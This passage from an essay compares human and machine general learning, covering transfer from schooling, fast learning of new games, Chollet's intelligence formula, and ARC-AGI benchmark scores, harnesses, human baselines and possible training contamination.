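| People with the same earlier test score who then had more or less schooling | 1.2 |
| People just before and after a law that kept pupils in school longer | 2.1 |
| Children of nearly the same age on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

The average gain was about 3.4 points, and gains appeared on all the broad kinds of ability tested. Some lasted into old age. This is the best evidence that learning can raise a wide range of scores, but schools teach vocabulary, arithmetic and how to sit a test, so part of the gain may be near transfer to many tests at once. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied about a thousand Scots who were tested at age 11 and again at about 70. Education seemed to have improved particular skills directly instead of raising the g factor that the tests share.

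Sala and colleagues argue that if years of school have only a modest effect, a few weeks of training can hardly have a larger one. The arithmetic supports them. A gain of 3.4 points from a year of school is an effect size of 0.23. If a school year has 900 hours of lessons, a 20-hour course that was equally effective per hour would have an effect of about 0.005, which is too small for any training study to detect. Long and varied learning may therefore produce gains slowly, even though Sala and colleagues found that short courses had no effect.

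### Learning a new game in minutes

None of this explains how quickly people pick up tasks they have never tried. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum (2015) measured this with 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. They showed people one example of an unfamiliar character and asked them to find the same character, in someone else's handwriting, among twenty from the same alphabet. People were wrong 4.5 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for random guessing.

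A neural network of the kind then common in image recognition made about three times as many errors as people did. A program that Lake and colleagues designed for the task had an error rate of 3.3 per cent, slightly lower than people's. It treated each character as a series of pen strokes and had learned from other alphabets what strokes are usually like. The comparison suggests that people also rely on such knowledge. The participants had been reading and writing for decades, so each new character was an example of something very familiar.

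In 2017 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues recorded people learning several old Atari video games from scratch. The players did well within minutes, while the best learning programs of the time needed hundreds of hours of play. Tsividis and other colleagues later built a program that starts with the assumption that a game contains objects, agents with goals, and rules for what happens when two things touch. Across 90 simple games, it learned about as fast as people did. This shows that such assumptions are enough to make fast learning possible, though it does not prove that people learn in the same way.

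People can judge a game before they have played it. In 2025 Katherine Collins and colleagues described 121 board games, almost all of them new, to more than a thousand people. Many were variants of noughts and crosses with bigger boards or altered rules. People's opinions on how fair or enjoyable each game would be were consistent and mostly sensible. The researchers could predict these opinions with a model that simulates a few quick games, in which each player looks barely one move ahead and prefers moves that make progress or block the opponent. A beginner needs only an idea of the goal and a rough sense of what leads towards it, although an expert searches much further.

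### A game in disguise

Rachit Dubey, Pulkit Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this sort of speed depends on priors, the assumptions a learner brings to a task. They made a simple game in which a player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, and collects a key to open a door. Players received no instructions but usually finished in under two minutes. They could guess from the pictures that spikes hurt and that keys open doors.

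The researchers then changed the pictures but kept the rules, so the game was exactly as complicated as before. When plain coloured blocks replaced the ladders, spikes and key, people took more than twice as long. Other versions used misleading pictures, made empty space look full of objects, or made two ladders look different from each other. When the researchers removed all these visual clues together, people took more than twenty minutes and their characters died many more times.

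The most general assumptions mattered most. Losing the meaning of a key hurt people's performance less than losing the ability to tell objects from background, or to expect that things that look alike behave alike. A program that learned the game by trial and error was far slower than people on the original version, but most of the disguises barely affected it because it did not use the clues they hid. Assumptions that speed up learning in familiar settings can therefore slow it down in strange ones, as the No Free Lunch theorem would suggest.

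Some of these assumptions appear within months of birth. In 1987 Renée Baillargeon showed babies of three to five months a screen that swung backwards and seemed to pass through a box hidden behind it. Many looked longer at this than at a screen that stopped where the box should have been, as if they expected the box to still be there. In 1998 Amanda Woodward let babies watch a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. When the toys changed places, the babies looked longer if the hand reached for the other toy than if it followed the first toy to its new position. They seemed to see the first toy as the goal of the reach. Even a three-month-old has had some experience, so these results don't show how much comes from evolution and how much a child learns very early.

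### General learners with particular skills

People can learn Finnish, plumbing and bridge, which suggests a general ability, but getting better at bridge does not help with plumbing, which suggests a collection of separate skills. These findings are compatible. A learner's breadth depends on which subjects it can learn at all, whereas transfer experiments measure whether having just learned one subject helps it with another. A single general method of learning could produce many skills without transfer between them if each skill consisted mostly of knowledge about its own subject and the method did not improve with use.

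The usual experiments also miss most of what people carry over. The trained and control groups have both spent years learning to read, to handle objects and to guess what other people want. This helps both groups equally on the final test, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's gain from the other's. When Dubey and colleagues made part of this knowledge unusable, people became more than ten times slower. So people bring a great deal to a new problem, but it comes from what they inherited or learned early and use every day, with very little from recent training.

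LeCun can reasonably claim that human skill is specialised, with even a chess player's memory tied to particular squares, and that people learn fast mainly in worlds that match their expectations. But it doesn't follow that people have no general ability. Expectations about objects and goals apply to kitchens, card games and aircraft, and people could still learn the game, though slowly, when most of the clues were removed.

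Hassabis can claim that human ability is broad, because people learn games and writing systems that did not exist when their brains evolved, and they need very little experience to do it. He has less support if general ability means readily applying insights from one subject to another, since most of Gick and Holyoak's volunteers failed to apply a story they had memorised minutes earlier to a similar problem.

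The results on schooling are encouraging for researchers who expect general learning methods to supply the software, since broad training goes with broad gains. The program that matched people at 90 games is also encouraging, although its designers wrote its assumptions about objects and goals by hand, and researchers still dispute whether a system can learn equally good assumptions from data. The training studies give reason to doubt that practice on a few demanding tasks, such as chess or mathematics, will by itself make a system better at everything else, because it does not do so for people, the only known general problem-solvers.

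Chen and colleagues, who think that AI already has human-level intelligence, can use the same failures to argue that machines need not meet a standard that people themselves don't meet. A model that does well on a problem in one form and badly in another behaves like the children in Kolkata and Delhi. But a fair comparison also has to include what people do well, and people usually understand an unfamiliar game within minutes of starting it.

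## Can machines learn kinds of problem they have not met?

It is hard to test whether machines learn unfamiliar games as quickly as people do, because a high score may only show that a developer supplied enough practice. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, made this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A score measures skill, and developers can raise a system's skill at one task almost without limit by building in knowledge or adding training. Chollet therefore proposed to measure how efficiently a system turns what it started with, and what it has experienced since, into new skills. Without its weighting terms, his formula is

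intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

- Skill is the level of performance the system reaches on a task.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much of a good solution the system has to work out for itself, because its experience does not contain it.
- Priors are how much of the solution the system had before it started.
- Experience is how much relevant information it received while learning.

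Suppose two systems reach the same skill on an equally difficult task, and each starts with priors worth 2 units. If one needs 8 units of experience and the other needs 98, their totals are 10 and 100, so the first scores ten times as high on that task. A chess program with every good move built in would score close to zero, even if it never lost, because it would have nothing to learn.

Chollet defines the last three quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter do for the complexity of an environment, so nobody can calculate them exactly. He designed his ARC tests to keep priors and experience small instead. The puzzles rely only on ideas that people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. Each puzzle has its own rule and gives the solver very little to learn it from. But the tests account only for the experience a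 system gets during a puzzle, not for its earlier training.

### Three generations of tests

The first two ARC tests use coloured grids, like the puzzle with red and blue squares that illustrated program synthesis. The third uses games. The times and early scores below come from the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the later scores for the first two tests come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

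| Test | What the solver has to do | Typical time for a person | Early best score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find a rule from a few pairs of grids | 30 seconds | About 20% (2020) | 97.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Find several rules and combine them | 5 minutes | 24% (2025 contest) | 90.4% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learn a game without instructions | 7 minutes | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

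The early scores on the grid tests came from contests with tight limits on computing power, so larger systems could have scored higher. But larger language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 until developers trained them to reason at length.

ARC-AGI-2 is harder for people too. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that only two to five of nine testers found the intended solution, and argues that models had already passed the human baseline.

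### A maze that nobody explains

One of the 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nobody tells the player this. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use a few keys, an undo button or a click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, which removes the clues that helped Dubey's volunteers guess that spikes hurt and keys open doors.

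A player might press a key, see one shape move, and conclude that they control it. After running into another shape and losing, they might try to find out whether it stands still or follows a route. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Nine of the 13 people who tried the game tu93 finished all nine levels, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

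The designers considered two games too similar to count as separate problems if one program could solve both while being no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This is a rare attempt to define a "kind of problem" precisely, but it only compares the games with one another and doesn't measure how much they resemble a model's training data.

A player's score depends on the number of actions they take on their first attempt. The score for a level is

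level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

where the human figure is the median among the testers who completed that level. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the median gets 1 per cent of the credit, and a model that takes fewer can earn slightly more than full credit. Thinking costs nothing, since only moves in the game count. Later levels also carry more weight, with level 2 counting twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on.

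Suppose the median is 20 actions on every level of a six-level game. A model completes the first three levels in 20, 25 and 40 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.64 and 0.25, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25) / 21, or 14 per cent.

Under this formula, a model can complete some levels and still get a very low total. In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on the 55 games that ARC Prize keeps private for testing commercial models. If those games had six levels each, a model could get that score by completing the first level of six games at a human pace and nothing else. That is still a very poor result, because the first levels are so easy that random play sometimes completes them.

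### Why one model got two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on the same private games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing a long conversation. Each score is the best for its harness, and the reasoning settings differed slightly.

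The harnesses differ in how much earlier information they keep for the model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two ways in which the official harness removed information. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and the short notes in the model's replies. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record can hold at most about 42 pictures, while a game can last for hundreds of moves.

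One of OpenAI's settings keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, replaces old messages with a summary. Neither gives the model information about the games. With both on, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

| Model | Standard harness, private games | With OpenAI's context management |
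|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the easier public games |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9%, on the private games |

On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent, a very large improvement for two successive models from one company. Many news reports compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, but those figures come from different tests, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

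With no private reasoning, Astra scored 35.2 per cent on the standard harness and 96.7 per cent on the second harness, which has OpenAI's features. There was no private reasoning to keep, so most of that gain probably came from a better record of the game. On the standard harness, a little private reasoning lowered Astra's score to 17.5 per cent. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to think in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

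ARC Prize reports both scores. It uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. For a comparison with people, though, the higher score seems fairer, because the human testers could remember their earlier moves.

The objection to harnesses is stronger when they contain human-written advice about the games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0 on bp35. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

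### How well people do

ARC Prize says people can solve 100 per cent of the games, while OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public ones. Both figures can be right, because a game went into the test if at least two of about ten people finished it on their first attempt. "100 per cent" therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that any one person could solve them all.

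That threshold lets through games that most people fail. If each tester has a 30 per cent chance of finishing a game, at least two out of ten will finish it 85 per cent of the time. With a 20 per cent chance, the figure is still 62 per cent. The designers also revised or dropped games that too few people solved, so the claim reflects their choice of games as well as the testers' ability. The forum commenter momom2 calls this "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers picked the measure that gave the result they wanted. That is a fair criticism of the slogan, but ARC Prize stated the rule openly and later published the records of the public games.

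In those records, 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent) ended with every level complete. The success rate varied from ten out of ten on the game r11l to two out of 14 on bp35. OpenAI's 48 per cent figure is calculated slightly differently, with credit for completed levels in unfinished games and deductions for wasted moves.

The average also understates what people could do if they kept trying. The typical failed attempt lasted about six minutes, although testers had at least twenty. They earned $5 for each game they finished, so it made sense to abandon a hard game and look for an easier one.

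Even with this allowance, Astra did better than a typical person. It scored 62.7 per cent on the private games, which ARC Prize says are also harder for people, so the average tester would probably have scored below 48 per cent on them. With OpenAI's features, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. That median excludes everyone who failed the level. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

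But Astra cost much more than a person. Its 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

### New learning or wide preparation?

Astra's score cannot come from stored answers, since the private games are unpublished and ARC Prize deliberately made them different from the public ones. But developers have had access to the format since a preview in July 2025. They could have a model invent and solve thousands of similar games, check the solutions automatically and train a system on the successful attempts. A new game might then contain little that the system had not already encountered in training.

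ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to green and magenta by the numbers that ARC puzzles use for them, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This shows that the model had seen ARC puzzles, or text about them, but not how much that helped.

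The best evidence for the objection in the case of ARC-AGI-3 concerns Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. It also compares the model's ARC score with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less on Witness than on ARC. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

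Someone who knows the rules before making a move is recognising a type of game, as a chess master recognises a position. People constantly use this useful skill, but it is different from learning a new kind of problem. Witness is one person's test, though, and Ning says it cannot show what Anthropic trained on. A lower score on one unusual game could also be due to chance.

Astra's behaviour in tu93 looks more like learning. ARC Prize also ran it in a harness that let it write and run code, which the human testers could not do. Astra began with a program to find its way through the maze. It added rules for fighting guards, then a model of how the patrols moved, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. It built a description of this particular game and corrected it from evidence. It may still have learned how to do this from training on similar games, just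 as a scientist learns in the laboratory how to run an experiment.

More informative evidence would come from tests that vary how familiar a problem is.

- Testers could write games in a completely new format after a model's training has finished, and give them to people and the model on the same day. A model that had only prepared for ARC-like games should lose much more ground than people do.
- They could keep the look of a familiar game and reverse one of its rules. A good learner would drop its first assumption after a few failures, while a system that relied on recognition would keep making the moves that used to work.
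- A developer could train two copies of a model, one with puzzle games in its training and one without, and compare them on new games. This would be the most direct test, but it is expensive and only the developer can do it.

People would not pass such tests easily either. The children in Kolkata and Delhi could do sums in a market but not on paper, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a subject. People who played Dubey's game without its visual clues took more than ten times as long. If a model also slows down as problems become less familiar, that alone would not show that it cannot learn, and the relevant measure is how steeply its performance falls compared with a person's.

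ARC Prize's report on human performance cited the gap between people and models as evidence that AGI did not yet exist. That reasoning was sound, because a system that fails at simple games lacks something people have. But closing the gap removes only this piece of evidence.

### Other games, mental tests and research

Machines compared less favourably with people on a different set of new games. In February 2026, Lance Ying, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues published *AI GameStore*, with 100 games that language models and people had adapted from popular titles on Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam. Seven leading models and a group of people played them briefly. On most of the games, even the best models scored less than a tenth of the human average. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or learning how the game's world behaved.

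These games are more like the ones people play for fun than ARC's are, so human players may have had more relevant experience. The results also date from the same period as the 0.5 per cent score on ARC-AGI-3, and models improved enormously on that test within six months. Measuring whether they improved as much on these games would give good evidence of how far the gains extend.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used the kinds of mental test that psychologists give to people, rather than games. Their paper *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides the total score equally among ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analysis.

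| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its total score is a poor guide to current models. Its scores for separate abilities are more useful. Testers can often predict one of a person's abilities from the others, but GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Weighting the abilities equally is a choice that can mislead. A system that scored 90 per cent but had no long-term memory would count as nearly an AGI, yet it would be like a highly educated person who forgot each working day as soon as it ended.

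Games and mental tests do not cover problems where even the testers do not know what a good answer looks like. Kirgis and colleagues studied two such cases in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They took research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. When the team checked one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, the result was similar.

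Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and both models are older than Astra. But the pattern fits how developers train reasoning models, since a program can check whether code runs but not whether an experiment was worth doing.

### How much practice it takes

Astra needed less practice than people on ARC's games if practice is counted from the first move, but it had already trained on far more text than anyone could read. Its sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level, therefore looks excellent or terrible depending on whether the earlier training counts. Under Chollet's formula, any relevant part of that training would count, either as priors or as experience.

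One way to avoid this problem is to train a model from random parameters. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small Transformer this way for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It learned only from about a thousand ARC puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. It solved 44 per cent of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2.

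So a network can learn a lot about these puzzles without reading any text, and people may overestimate how much data the method needs. But Vakde notes that the training puzzles contain every concept the test requires. The drop from 44 to 7 per cent also suggests that the network did not learn to combine rules well. People solve the simpler puzzles easily without practising on the training puzzles, though they have had years of experience with objects and shapes.

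### Learning that lasts

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once people start using it. When Astra finishes tu93, what it has learned remains only in the record of that conversation, and a new conversation starts without that knowledge unless the harness saves notes. Notes can hold facts, such as a patrol's route, but they are less suited to skills, much as written instructions do not make someone a good driver.

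Compaction makes the record last longer but does not change the model. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of workaround a "capability contortion", because it uses a large working memory to make up for the lack of a long-term one. Compaction may be enough for a day-long task, but a summary of everything a person learns in a year at work would have to leave most of it out.

Developers can update a model's parameters, but new training tends to damage old skills. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, and then to add two. As it learned to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one. Larger networks still have this problem in a milder form. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that language models forget less when they learn a new task by reinforcement learning than when they copy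 worked examples, because reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour less.

ARC-AGI-3 scores each game separately, so it does not test this kind of learning. Harlow's experiments with monkeys suggest a simple test. Testers could give a model several hundred new games in a row, let it keep any notes or parameter changes it made, and see whether it learned the last games faster than the first. They should also have it replay some early games at the end to see whether it had forgotten them.

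### Problems in the physical world

The shortage of experience matters most for robots, since nobody can collect trillions of examples of hands at work from the internet. Robots have made progress in unfamiliar places, however. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It had learned from other robots, from pictures and text on the web, and from about 400 hours of housework by robots like itself. It had already practised the jobs themselves, such as putting dishes in a sink.

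Longer jobs were much harder. In a contest called BEHAVIOR at the end of 2025, simulated robots had to do 50 household tasks, and the organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations by people operating the robots. The winning system earned 26 per cent of the available credit, even though it had trained on about 200 demonstrations of each task. Robots may have improved since then, but the contest shows that their physical skill lagged far behind the reasoning of language models, which were already winning olympiad medals.

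Many definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks, so it is debatable whether an inability to do physical tasks counts against a general problem-solver. A model that can identify why a lamp has stopped working has solved the problem in one sense, even if it cannot change the bulb. But people often find the fault by handling the lamp, for instance by wiggling the plug to see if the light flickers. A system that cannot do this needs a person to carry out its experiments and report the results.
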